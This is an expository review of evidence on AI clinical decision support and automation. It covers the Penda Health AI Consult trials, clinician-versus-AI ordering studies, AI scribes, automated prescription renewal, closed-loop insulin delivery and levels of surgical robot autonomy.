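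### Criticism at Penda Health

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Penda's software, AI Consult, checks the officers' work as they type. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe the tool and its first large test in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*.

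An earlier version ran only when a clinician pressed a button, and clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. The newer version runs automatically whenever the clinician finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines. The software sends what the clinician has written so far to a language model, GPT-4o, along with a summary of relevant guidelines and examples of good and bad practice. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

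Green produces a tick, and yellow produces a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red is for serious problems and produces a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing, though they can still keep the original plan.

Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics, and the study covered nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 doctors then looked for errors in the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had used AI Consult. The table gives the results for the main study period.

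| Part of the visit | Relative reduction in errors | Visits needed to prevent one error |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% | 11.3 |
| Tests | 10.3% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 13.9 |

The last row implies that the panel found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. But when two doctors on the panel rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly better than chance on whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

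The criticism had little effect until Penda persuaded clinicians to act on it. At first, 35–40% of visits with the tool ended with an unresolved red alert, a rate similar to that among clinicians without the tool, for whom the software ran silently in the background. Penda then appointed a champion at each clinic, coached clinicians individually and showed them how their rates compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool but stayed at 40% among the others. In the first month, AI Consult reduced treatment errors by only 4.3%, which was not statistically significant. The larger reductions in the table therefore came from the software combined with a management campaign.

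The share of visits with a red alert on the first check also fell from 45% to 35% in the group with the tool. Clinicians may have learned to practise better, or learned what to write to avoid an alert.

The panel found treatment errors in 68.1% of visits that ended with a red alert about treatment and in 33.6% of those that ended with a green tick. For diagnosis, the figures were 46.2% and 20.5%. The colours were therefore informative, but a clinician who treated green as approval would have missed many errors. Penda had added the tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would appear, so removing it would bring back that problem.

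### Effects on patients

The 2025 study did not show that patients in the AI group recovered better than those in the other group. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial whose main outcome was patients' health. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group.

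The groups had different mixes of clinics; one clinic, for example, contributed 24 patients to the comparison group and 329 to the AI group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not establish a benefit, and a large benefit is unlikely. It found no sign that the tool was unsafe, but it was too small to rule out rare harms.

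Experts again rated the notes of clinicians with AI Consult more highly, including the diagnoses and treatment plans. They also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8% safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the alerts fully and 57.3% partly, and ignored the rest. The experts considered 71.6% of these responses unjustified. The trial offered clinicians no additional incentives to use the tool, and their failure to act on good criticism may help explain why patients did not clearly benefit.

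Some benefits are also too rare for a trial of this size to detect. A clinician named Njeri credits AI Consult with catching a child's condition that she would otherwise have missed (Michigan Public, 2026). A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment, and the child may need surgery. According to Agweyu and colleagues, detecting a modest difference in outcomes such as hospital admission or death could require more than 100,000 patients.

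Another possibility is that the tool improved the notes more than the care. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a similar tool at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers with less training than a doctor examined each patient and wrote a plan, which they could revise after receiving feedback from a language model. A doctor examined the same patient separately, provided the actual treatment, and later compared the plans from before and after the feedback without knowing which was which.

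The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of the 660 patients and their diagnoses for 41%. Academic doctors who read only the written notes preferred the revised plans. But the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and the revised plans were no closer to their own. The feedback led health workers to drop malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add unnecessary laboratory tests for anaemia and urinary infections.

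The language model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. Its recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a health worker's plan away from the doctor's plan as towards it. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the helpful ones, even though they had made their own plans first and knew that the feedback might be wrong.

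Part of the problem was that the model received only what the health worker had written down. Its advice improved when the researchers gave it the symptoms the doctor had recorded, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'. Doctors also make mistakes, so their plans are an imperfect standard. Even so, the study gives a reason to doubt that better ratings of the notes in Kenya mean equally large improvements in care.

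### Evidence for several options

Some researchers think software should stop offering an answer for the clinician to accept or reject. Sokol and colleagues object that most so-called decision support presents "ready-made conclusions" that compete with the doctor's judgement.

In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed an alternative called evaluative AI. The software shows people the evidence for and against each of their own hypotheses, rather than making a recommendation and then justifying it. If Mrs Hale's doctor asked about a leak and then a bleed, the program would set out the findings for and against each. The doctor would have to compare the two, and so would think about the patient rather than about whether to trust the software. But if the program only assesses hypotheses the doctor raises, it cannot help a doctor who never thinks of a leak.

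Shao Zhang and colleagues applied a related idea to sepsis in 2024. Their prototype, SepsisLab, forecasts how a patient's risk of sepsis will change, shows how uncertain the forecast is and suggests laboratory tests that would reduce the uncertainty. This helps clinicians with an intermediate step, deciding what to find out next. For Mrs Hale at two in the morning, it might have suggested measuring her lactate. Six clinicians who evaluated SepsisLab gave encouraging feedback, but the evaluation did not measure whether the prototype improved care.

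Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how such information changes a doctor's thinking. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* treats the display as separate pieces of information, called reasoning cues, each of which may influence a decision differently. They studied eight kinds, including unusual features of the patient, a risk score, the treatments that other clinicians had chosen for similar patients, and a recommended plan. To produce the cues, they trained a model on intensive care records and used it to find the 100 most similar patients.

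The researchers first joined six intensive care teams on their morning rounds and interviewed clinicians about difficult decisions. They then asked 25 doctors in advanced specialist training to think aloud while deciding how to treat four patients with complicated sepsis. Each doctor had a different AI display for each of three patients and no AI for the other.

A cue could be useful even when the doctor did not do what it seemed to suggest. One display showed that a patient called Deborah had a history of heart valve disease, which is a reason to be careful with fluid, but her latest heart scan found no such disease. Four of the five doctors who saw the cue looked for more evidence about her heart and concluded that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six doctors without AI gave her more than a litre.

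Mentioning a treatment also made doctors much more likely to consider it. For a patient called Richard, 12 of the 19 doctors whose display mentioned diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) considered giving them, and nine of those 12 did. Only one of the six doctors without AI considered them. A list of options can therefore influence doctors even if the software does not recommend any of them.

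Information about other clinicians' choices was also persuasive. One doctor was inclined to stop a patient's fluids and give diuretics, saw that "pretty much nobody did that", and looked for another approach. But a treatment can be common out of habit, and the records came from a single American hospital, so the display might discourage a good treatment because doctors there rarely used it.

The doctors mostly did not want help with decisions that guidelines already settle, such as whether to start antibiotics when they first suspect sepsis. They were more interested in help with choices that vary between doctors, such as how much fluid to give and when to withdraw treatment. On Mrs Hale's ward, decision support would therefore show evidence about fluid, on which NICE and SCCM disagree.

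The study shows how cues can change a doctor's reasoning but not whether they improve it. The cases had no agreed right answers, and only five or six doctors saw each combination of patient and display. Giving Deborah more fluid, for example, is a bolder decision but may not be a better one.

### Who should go first

A hospital also has to decide whether doctors see the AI's answer before or after they form their own. If the AI goes first, it can bring up a diagnosis the doctor has not considered and save time, but its answer may become the doctor's starting point. If the doctor goes first, they can compare two separate opinions, but may be reluctant to abandon their own.

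Older research gives some support to letting clinicians decide first. Vasey, Ursprung and colleagues (2021) reviewed 37 studies of diagnostic imaging software in *Association of Clinician Diagnostic Performance With Machine Learning–Based Decision Support Systems*. Clinicians' performance improved more often in studies that showed them the software's output after they had made their own decision. But the studies tested different tools on different diseases, typically with about four clinicians each, so the order may not explain the difference.

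Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues compared the two orders in *Who Goes First?* (2022), with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether the AI was right or wrong. They also found the AI less useful, and were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Recording a provisional answer did not lengthen the task.

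Zana Buçinca and colleagues found a similar tradeoff in a 2021 experiment on food choices. Requiring people to think before using an AI's advice made them less likely to follow it when it was wrong, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this error most.

*From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 trial with 70 clinicians by Selin Everett and colleagues, found no clear advantage to having either the AI or the clinician give an assessment first. The program compared the two assessments and commented on where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they did, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those using conventional resources scored 75%. Discussing the disagreements may matter more than the order of the assessments.

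Making clinicians commit to an answer therefore seems to protect them from bad advice partly by making them less open to all advice. This would help if the AI often misses leaks, but it could reduce accuracy if the AI rarely makes mistakes.

Assessing a case before seeing the AI's output does not always keep the clinician's judgement independent. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. They changed some ratings because the AI showed them something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted it more than their own judgement. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI, so a doctor can become more certain without looking at the image again.

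Studies of this kind can also exaggerate the benefit of AI, because a second look at a case may improve diagnosis by itself. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 physicians diagnosed the same 40 cases before and after receiving AI help on the same day. A comparison group that looked at the cases twice without AI would have separated the effect of the AI from the effect of the second look.

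Penda had to time its software's checks to come after the clinician's first thoughts but before the final decision. It first checked the plan when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Checking each part of the record as the clinician finished it solved this, but only once the software could respond within about three seconds. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicines, so Penda had to persuade them to write during the visit.

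### When the AI does better alone

A clinician working with an AI does not always do better than the AI alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 American physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians with conventional resources.

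GPT-4 is now several generations old, and clinicians have since done better with AI in some trials. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later GPT-4 trial in which physicians improved modestly, and suggests that clinicians may benefit more if they are trained or if the software works with them throughout the diagnosis. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI alone scored 90%, and the scores of clinicians using it were not significantly different. The nudge trial used the much newer ChatGPT-5.1, but the researchers put errors into half of its recommendations, so the results cannot show how physicians would compare with the unaltered model.

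A more accurate AI is also harder for a clinician to improve on. Let *p* be the chance that the AI's answer is right, *r* the chance that the clinician abandons a right answer, and *w* the chance that the clinician replaces a wrong answer with the right one. The clinician and the AI together are right with probability *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*w*. They do better than the AI alone only if *r* is less than *w*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

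Suppose a clinician can correct half of the AI's mistakes. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the clinician improves on it only if they reject fewer than 5.6% of its right answers. If the AI is right 98% of the time, the limit falls to about 1%. Few people in the Kenyan or Nigerian study would have met this standard, since the clinicians in Kenya often failed to act on sound criticism and the health workers in Nigeria could hardly distinguish good advice from bad.

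This does not mean that hospitals should let the AI decide alone. The model's score on written cases is partly due to the work of the people who selected the findings. In the Nigerian study, which was closer to real care, the model's advice was about as likely to move a plan away from the doctor's as towards it. Vasey and colleagues also found mixed results for older imaging software. Clinicians using the software did better than the software alone in 45 of 75 comparisons and worse in 25, although few of the studies tested whether these differences were statistically significant.

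The case for human control is strongest when the clinician has information that the software lacks, for example that Mrs Hale's pain has got worse. A clinician who has the same data as the software, and only a vague feeling that the software is wrong, has less reason to overrule it, especially if it has a better record on similar cases. Requiring the clinician's approval in that situation would make someone responsible for the decision but might not make it more accurate.

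Some decisions also depend on what the patient wants. If Mrs Hale's leak needs a second operation, a program may estimate her chances of survival with and without it better than the surgeon can. But she is awake and lucid, so someone still has to ask her whether she wants the operation.

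## Support for operation: carrying out the decision

Mrs Hale's doctor decides to give her an antibiotic that is not a penicillin and 250 ml of fluid to start with, and to call the surgeon. The plan is sound, but someone still has to enter the orders, set the pump and make the call. Software can check this work, prepare it for approval, or do it without approval.

### Slips and mistakes

In *Human Error* (1990), the psychologist James Reason distinguished errors in a plan from errors in carrying it out. A mistake is a wrong plan. A slip is an action that differs from what the person intended, and a lapse is a step the person forgot.

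A mistake and a slip can produce the same wrong order. It is a mistake if Mrs Hale's doctor orders piperacillin–tazobactam without knowing about her allergy, and a slip if the doctor knows about the allergy but clicks the wrong line of the drug menu. An allergy warning can catch both. But no warning will appear if the doctor enters the right antibiotic for Mrs Hale in the chart of the patient in the next bed, who has no allergies.

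Jason Adelman and colleagues tested two ways to prevent wrong-patient orders in a randomised trial with more than 4,000 clinicians, published in 2013. Asking clinicians to click to confirm the patient's identity reduced these errors by 16%. Making them retype the patient's initials, sex and age reduced them by 41%. The researchers counted orders that a clinician quickly cancelled and then entered for someone else, so they would have missed errors that nobody noticed.

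Retyping the patient's initials works against slips because the clinician knows which patient they meant. It does nothing about mistakes, because a doctor who wrongly thinks Mrs Hale is bleeding will type her initials correctly and order the transfusion. That doctor needs new information or criticism of the plan.

Automating the action removes some slips, but the machine will carry out a mistaken plan as accurately as a good one. People can also make new slips when they set up the machine.

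### Drafted notes and orders

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Some scribes also prepare orders for the doctor to sign. This is roughly level 5 on the ten-level scale of automation, because nothing takes effect until a person approves it.

Paul Lukac and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in Los Angeles to one of two scribes or to neither for two months. Physicians given Nabla cut their note-writing time by 9.5% compared with the group without a scribe. The 1.7% reduction with Microsoft's DAX Copilot was not statistically significant. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so the time saved per use may have been larger. They also reported occasional clinically significant inaccuracies.

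A trial by Majid Afshar and colleagues, also published in 2025, gave 66 clinicians a scribe in stages. Their scores for exhaustion and disengagement improved, but their professional fulfilment did not clearly rise. The clinicians knew when they had the scribe, so some of the improvement may reflect their expectations.

Both trials mainly measured the effect on clinicians, so they don't establish whether scribes make care safer. If a scribe writes "fifty" when the doctor said "fifteen", the error is in effect the same as a slip by the doctor. The doctor can catch it by reading the draft, but may not do so until several patients later, when they remember the conversation less clearly. The wrong dose may mislead the next reader if it is in a note, and can reach the pharmacy with one click if it is in a drafted order.

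### Prescription renewal in Utah

In January 2026, Utah and the company Doctronic announced a pilot in which software renews some prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The software checks that the patient is in Utah and retrieves their prescription history, and the patient answers questions about their health. The software then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor.

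The pilot covers about 190 common drugs. It excludes painkillers, drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and injections. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the software can act alone in that class.

Reviewing 250 cases can reveal common errors but not rare ones. If the physicians found no serious errors among them, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, or 120 serious errors in 10,000 renewals (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases). The reviews therefore need to continue in some form after the first 250.

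Renewing a prescription involves a decision as well as an operation, because the drug a clinician chose earlier may no longer be right for the patient. If a surgeon had deliberately stopped Mrs Hale's beta blocker and the pharmacy's history did not show it, the software could carry out the renewal without a slip and still be wrong to renew the drug. The main protection against this is the software's questions to Mrs Hale, which depend on her knowing why the surgeon stopped it.

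### Insulin delivery as a closed loop

Automated insulin delivery leaves a person even less to do when a dose is given. Software calculates each dose and a pump delivers it, day and night. Too little insulin leaves blood glucose high, which damages the body over years, while too much can make someone lose consciousness within hours.

*Hypoglycemia and Hyperglycemia According to Type of Diabetes* describes one such system, CamAPS HX. A sensor worn on the body measures glucose and sends the readings to a phone app. The user starts the app by entering their body weight and usual daily insulin dose. Every 8 to 12 minutes, the app calculates a rate of insulin delivery and sends it to the pump by Bluetooth. The default glucose target is 104 mg/dL, and the user can set it anywhere from 80 to 200.

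The app uses model predictive control, in which a mathematical model forecasts how glucose will respond to different doses. In a simplified form, the algorithm chooses a series of future insulin rates *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on to minimise

Σ(*G*ₖ − *G*\*)² + λ Σ(*u*ₖ − *u*ₖ₋₁)²

Here *G*ₖ is the predicted glucose at step *k*, *G*\* is the target, and λ determines how strongly the algorithm avoids sudden changes in dose. The pump delivers only the first rate in the series. When the next reading arrives, the algorithm recalculates the whole series.

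The forecast has to extend well ahead because insulin keeps working for hours. If two people have a glucose level of 180, the one who had a large dose an hour ago needs less insulin now. A related system, CamAPS FX, calculates insulin needs for the next 2.5 to 4 hours, according to *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*.

The user still replaces the sensor, refills the pump and responds to alarms. They can also press "boost" for more insulin or "ease-off" for less, for example before exercise. In most commercial systems they also have to announce meals. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* notes that people often misjudge the carbohydrates or forget to enter them. Misjudging them is a mistake and forgetting to enter them is a lapse, and both lead to poorer glucose control after eating.

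Some systems can work without meal announcements. *Fully closed-loop systems* describes a trial in which 16 adolescents at a camp spent three days entering their carbohydrates exactly, three days entering them roughly and three days not announcing meals. Their glucose was in the target range for an average of 79.9% to 83.3% of the time, depending on the condition. The trial was too small and short to establish that announcements are unnecessary.

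Users may keep checking what an automated insulin pump is doing. Before deciding how to handle a snack, one young person interviewed for *Obviously, Nothing's Gonna Happen in Five Minutes* looked at a symbol on the pump's display to see whether the pump was reducing or stopping insulin. The pump did much of the dosing, but its forecast also helped this user understand their condition.

If the sensor stops sending readings, the algorithm cannot calculate new doses. The system then generally returns to a preprogrammed background rate, and the user has to measure their glucose and decide on any extra insulin. A wrong reading is harder to handle because the system continues to act on it. For instance, lying on a sensor at night can produce a falsely low reading, and the pump then withholds insulin the sleeper needs.

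Insulin delivery can also fail. If the tube into the body is blocked, glucose rises and the algorithm increases the dose, but no insulin arrives. *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise*, a position statement, advises against manual correction doses in CamAPS FX's automatic mode except after a blockage or similar problem. The system's main "active insulin" figure leaves out insulin the algorithm has delivered, so someone worried about a high reading could see little active insulin and add a dose they do not need.

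Trials of automated insulin delivery have found large benefits. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes one in which 26 people on dialysis used CamAPS HX and their usual insulin treatment for 20 days each. Their glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 52.8% of the time with CamAPS HX and 37.7% with usual treatment, a difference of more than three and a half hours a day. One person had severe hypoglycemia during the CamAPS HX period, but the algorithm was not operating at the time. During usual treatment, participants wore a sensor whose readings they could not see, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the readings rather than from automating the doses.

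Ali, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, combined ten randomised trials with 786 participants and found that automated delivery increased the time glucose was in the normal range by 22 percentage points. *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* reports a six-month trial at 32 centres. Among people with poor glucose control at the start, automation reduced HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over recent months, by 0.7 percentage points more than injections did. Among those with better control, it reduced the time with low glucose by 4.8 percentage points.

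Insulin dosing suits automation because the goal is a glucose level that a sensor can measure every few minutes, so the loop can correct many of its own errors. There is no such measure for Mrs Hale's antibiotic, because her temperature might not fall for a day even if the drug is right.

### Where surgical robots stand

A surgical robot may look independent even when a surgeon controls every movement. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) classified 49 robots that the FDA had cleared by December 2023.

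| Level | What the robot does | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assists under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 |
| 2 | Carries out a preprogrammed task | 4 |
| 3 | Produces a plan for the individual patient and carries it out under supervision | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | Works with greater independence, up to full autonomy | 0 |

The three robots at level 3 mill bone for joint replacements, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. *Convergence of need technology and culture driving the era of physical AI* (Prat, Francos and colleagues, 2026) also reports no commercial surgical robot above level 3.

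In 2025, an experimental Johns Hopkins robot called SRT-H carried out steps of gallbladder removal on eight pig gallbladders outside the body. *Robot Achieves Complex Surgery Autonomously Through AI Training*, from Neuroscience News, reports that it succeeded every time without human help. One part of its software chose the next task and corrected errors, and another controlled the movements. The Independent reports that the robot was slower than a surgeon but got comparable results.

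The most advanced demonstration on living animals by late 2026 was probably an appendix removal in rabbits. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary instruments and recorded 849 attempts at the procedure on four live rabbits. They trained a model on the recordings and used it to control two robot arms operating on four other rabbits.

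In three of the four rabbits, the robot gripped the appendix, lifted it and cut it off with an electrically heated instrument. This took between 15 and 34 seconds, and the surgeon did not touch the instruments. In the fourth, one arm was near the limit of its movement, so a safety control stopped it before the model could act, and a surgeon finished by hand. All four survived the week of follow-up.

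The surgeon placed the instruments beforehand and pressed a key to tell the robot when to move to the next phase, and Yee and colleagues do not claim full autonomy. They had built software to recognise the four phases from the video, but it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time, about as often as random guessing would.

It is hard to say which robot is more autonomous. SRT-H chose its own next step but worked on dead tissue, which does not bleed or move with breathing, whereas the rabbit robot cut living tissue but could not detect how far the operation had progressed.

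A robot's appearance is an even poorer guide to how much it does on its own. In July 2026, surgeons controlled humanoid robots that removed gallbladders from live pigs (Cockerill, *World First*, 2026). ABC News described the operations as a first (*Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time*, 2026).

### One label for several abilities

Experts disagree about which level a system belongs to. Prat and colleagues give bone drilling as an example of level 2, where the surgeon supplies all the parameters. Lee and colleagues put a bone-milling robot at level 3 because it plans the cuts as well as making them. In *Surgery 4.0*, Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026) put robotic bone milling at level 4 because the machine removes the bone while the surgeon only supervises. They also consider pacemakers level 5 "in all but name".

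A single level can also cover very different risks. *A Robotic Ultrasound System for Automated Abdominal Aorta Screening* describes a level 3 robot that moves a probe over the abdomen and measures the aorta. A poor scan can be repeated, but a level 3 milling robot removes bone irreversibly.

A robot may also carry out steps automatically that surgeons have planned. In *Unleashing the Potential*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2025) used a robot to repair bulges in the main abdominal artery of four patients. Surgeons measured the arteries on scans and calculated how far and how fast each device should move. The robot then advanced a stent graft, a tube that lines the artery, at 10 mm per second and slowed to 1 mm per second near the target. Surgeons loaded the devices, did one difficult step by hand and confirmed each automatic step before the next began.

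All four repairs succeeded. The paper also reports that automation shortened the procedure from 180 minutes to 128, but the comparison is between automatic repairs on 3D-printed models and earlier hand-controlled repairs on patients, so it is weak evidence that automation saves time.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, propose reporting separately what the robot can sense, plan or execute; what the AI can recommend; how far the workflow can proceed without continuous input; and what authority people keep. The table applies their proposal to systems described above.

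| System | Sensing and execution | Recommending | Workflow | Human authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CamAPS HX | Measures glucose and delivers insulin | Chooses the dose without seeking approval | Continues day and night | User sets the target and can adjust or stop delivery |
| Aortic repair robot | Moves devices by set distances and senses force | None; separate software helps plan | Stops after each step | Surgeon sets the movements and confirms each step |
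| Rabbit appendix robot | Sees the tissue, moves two instruments and cuts | None | Runs from first grip to cut if told the phase | Surgeon hands over control and can take it back |
| Utah renewal software | Reads the history and sends the prescription | Judges whether renewal is suitable | Completes a renewal or refers the patient | State limits the drugs; physicians check early cases |

Parasuraman and colleagues separated functions before this proposal, in 2000, and *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes a 2017 technical standard that separates generating, selecting, executing and monitoring an option. Surgical researchers later simplified these functions into one scale. Wu and colleagues also offer four overall levels, but advise assigning them to individual tasks.

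*A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (Shujaat, 2026) rates each function of a system separately, so software could be highly autonomous in planning but not in drilling. At Level 3, the system begins to act instead of only advising, and the framework requires checkpoints before irreversible steps. Nobody has yet tested whether dentists would apply the levels consistently.

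### When a machine can act alone

Another factor in Shujaat's framework is how long an action remains reversible. Software that plans a series of removable tooth aligners can revise the next one if a tooth moves the wrong way. A robot that drills the jaw for an implant has no comparable chance to correct an error. Even if both have the same level of autonomy, the robot needs a person's approval much closer to the action. Reversibility can also change within one procedure. A surgeon can withdraw a stent graft while it is still folded, but moving it is much harder once it has opened against the artery wall.

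The time available to intervene matters as much. The rabbit robot's controller limited its instruments to 50 mm per second. If a supervising surgeon took half a second to react, an instrument could travel 25 mm, a large distance in such a small animal, so human supervision could not be the only protection. The robot could therefore fire the cutting current only after passing five checks, including two consecutive requests from the model and a closed jaw on the cutting instrument. The aortic robot also stopped by itself if the resistance exceeded 2 newtons, roughly the weight of a 200-gram object.

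Insulin allows more time to respond. A person who notices their glucose falling can eat sugar, although they cannot remove insulin they have already received. They are less likely to notice during sleep, which is why the alarms matter.

Taking over from an automated system also requires someone who can do the task. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, holds that a system is under meaningful human control only if it responds to human reasons and at least one person who can influence it is morally responsible for what it does. If the person pressing a stop button does not know what to do next, the button may satisfy an engineer's definition of control but not this one. People who rarely do the task themselves may also perform it less well when they have to take over.

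In *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) recommend automating the hardest parts of a procedure first and leaving the easy ones to people. Their example is removing a clot from a brain artery at a small hospital, with a specialist supervising remotely. Local staff would insert the first tube, and a robot would steer through the arteries, pausing if it detected a fault.

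A robot linked to a distant specialist could remove clots from the brain's arteries in patients who would otherwise lose valuable time travelling. But the robot automates the part of the procedure that local staff cannot do, so Yang and colleagues want those staff trained in how and when to intervene. If the connection to the specialist fails halfway, the robot can pause without tearing an artery, but the clot is still blocking blood to the brain and there may be nobody in the building who can remove it.

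## Turning a stage model into a design specification

A design specification states what a system must do, who controls it and how to tell whether it works. For the clot-removing robot, it would name the person who takes over if the connection fails. A stage model helps designers write a specification by dividing clinical work into parts small enough to assign. The Clinical World Model, published in April 2026, attempts this and divides the work much more finely than a four-stage model does.

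### The Clinical World Model

*Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues, 2026) describes care as an interaction between a patient, a provider (any health worker) and an ecosystem, which includes records, devices and other staff. In its account, the provider draws cues from information, forms hypotheses from those cues, makes plans based on the hypotheses and then acts, and can return to an earlier step at any time. An AI system can engage with this process at seven points, which the paper calls anchoring layers. The examples in the last column apply the layers to Mrs Hale.

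| Anchoring layer | What happens there | Possible support |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Collecting and presenting data | Show her latest vital signs |
| Data Processor | Picking out what matters | Point out that her pulse has risen since ten o'clock |
| Hypothesis | Suggesting explanations | List a leak, a bleed and a clot |
| System I | Recognising a pattern quickly | Match her readings to those of past patients with leaks |
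| System II | Analysing deliberately | Set out the findings for and against each explanation |
| Reflection | Checking confidence and reasoning | Warn that a bleed would not explain her fever |
| Action | Carrying out the decision | Prepare the antibiotic order |

These layers fit the four stages only roughly. System I, System II and Reflection describe how a clinician is thinking, and a clinician can think in any of these ways about a diagnosis or a treatment. A designer who builds a tool for System II still has to specify whether it supports diagnosis or treatment.

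The designer also chooses how much authority the software has at each layer. In monitoring, the software observes the clinician's reasoning and gives feedback for learning or quality review, without directly influencing the current decision. In augmentation, the clinician still does the thinking, with the software's output as one input among others. In automation, the software does the work of that layer and people check it afterwards. A program that tracks Mrs Hale's pulse and sounds an alarm is not monitoring in this sense, because it affects her care that night.

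Finally, the designer specifies whom or what the software serves: the provider, the patient, the encounter between them, or the ecosystem, as when a program writes to a record or sends an ambulance. Seven layers, three modes and four kinds of user or endpoint make 84 patterns of engagement. Safavi-Naini and colleagues leave the layers for the ecosystem, which account for 21 of these patterns, to future research because a records system has no human reasoning to engage with.

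Five more dimensions describe the clinical situation: the condition, the phase of care, the setting, the task and the health worker's role. Multiplying the number of categories in each gives about 800 million situations, and including the patterns of engagement raises the total to about 67 billion combinations. Safavi-Naini and colleagues conclude that success in one combination is very little evidence of success in another.

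That seems too strong. They cite a review in which radiology models lost an average of 8% of their AUC, a measure of how well a model separates people with a disease from people without it, when tested on outside data. Few models kept their original performance, but an average loss of only 8% suggests that the original tests were a fairly good guide to performance on outside data. Moving a model to a different disease could reduce its AUC far more. A hospital cannot test billions of combinations, so it needs to know which changes matter most, and the stage model does not rank them.

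The model is a proposal that its creators say still needs prospective testing on real AI systems. There is no evidence yet that a tool's anchoring layer predicts how much the tool will help.

The most useful part for a designer is probably the requirement to declare the system's authority separately at each layer. The main example is a patch that records a patient's heart rhythm at home. The software collects and summarises the signal by itself, but it only suggests how urgent an abnormal rhythm is, and it asks a clinician to confirm before it sends an ambulance. A single label for the whole system would hide these differences. *BehaviorSFT* (Kim, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives clinical agents a single label of this kind, on a six-level scale adapted from driving automation.

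They also distinguish between software that responds to requests and software that gives warnings unprompted. The 84 patterns do not include this distinction, so a list of diagnoses could fit the same pattern whether or not a doctor requested it. However, doctors who do not suspect a mistake are unlikely to request the list.

### Should machines take over fast thinking?

The Clinical World Model includes a rule for choosing between automation and augmentation. System 1 tasks, in which a clinician recognises a familiar pattern, suit automation if developers can collect enough training data. System 2 tasks, such as unfamiliar cases and trade-offs between values, need augmentation because they involve moral judgement and accountability.

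A senior surgeon may recognise Mrs Hale's leak at once, while a junior doctor has to work it out, so the task doesn't belong to one system or the other, as the rule assumes. Taken literally, the rule would let software diagnose the leak alone when the surgeon is on call but only advise when the junior is, even though the junior is no better at working without it. If Norman and colleagues are right that a doctor's speed depends on the kind of knowledge they retrieve, the rule sorts tasks by the doctor's experience and is a poor guide to what the software can do.

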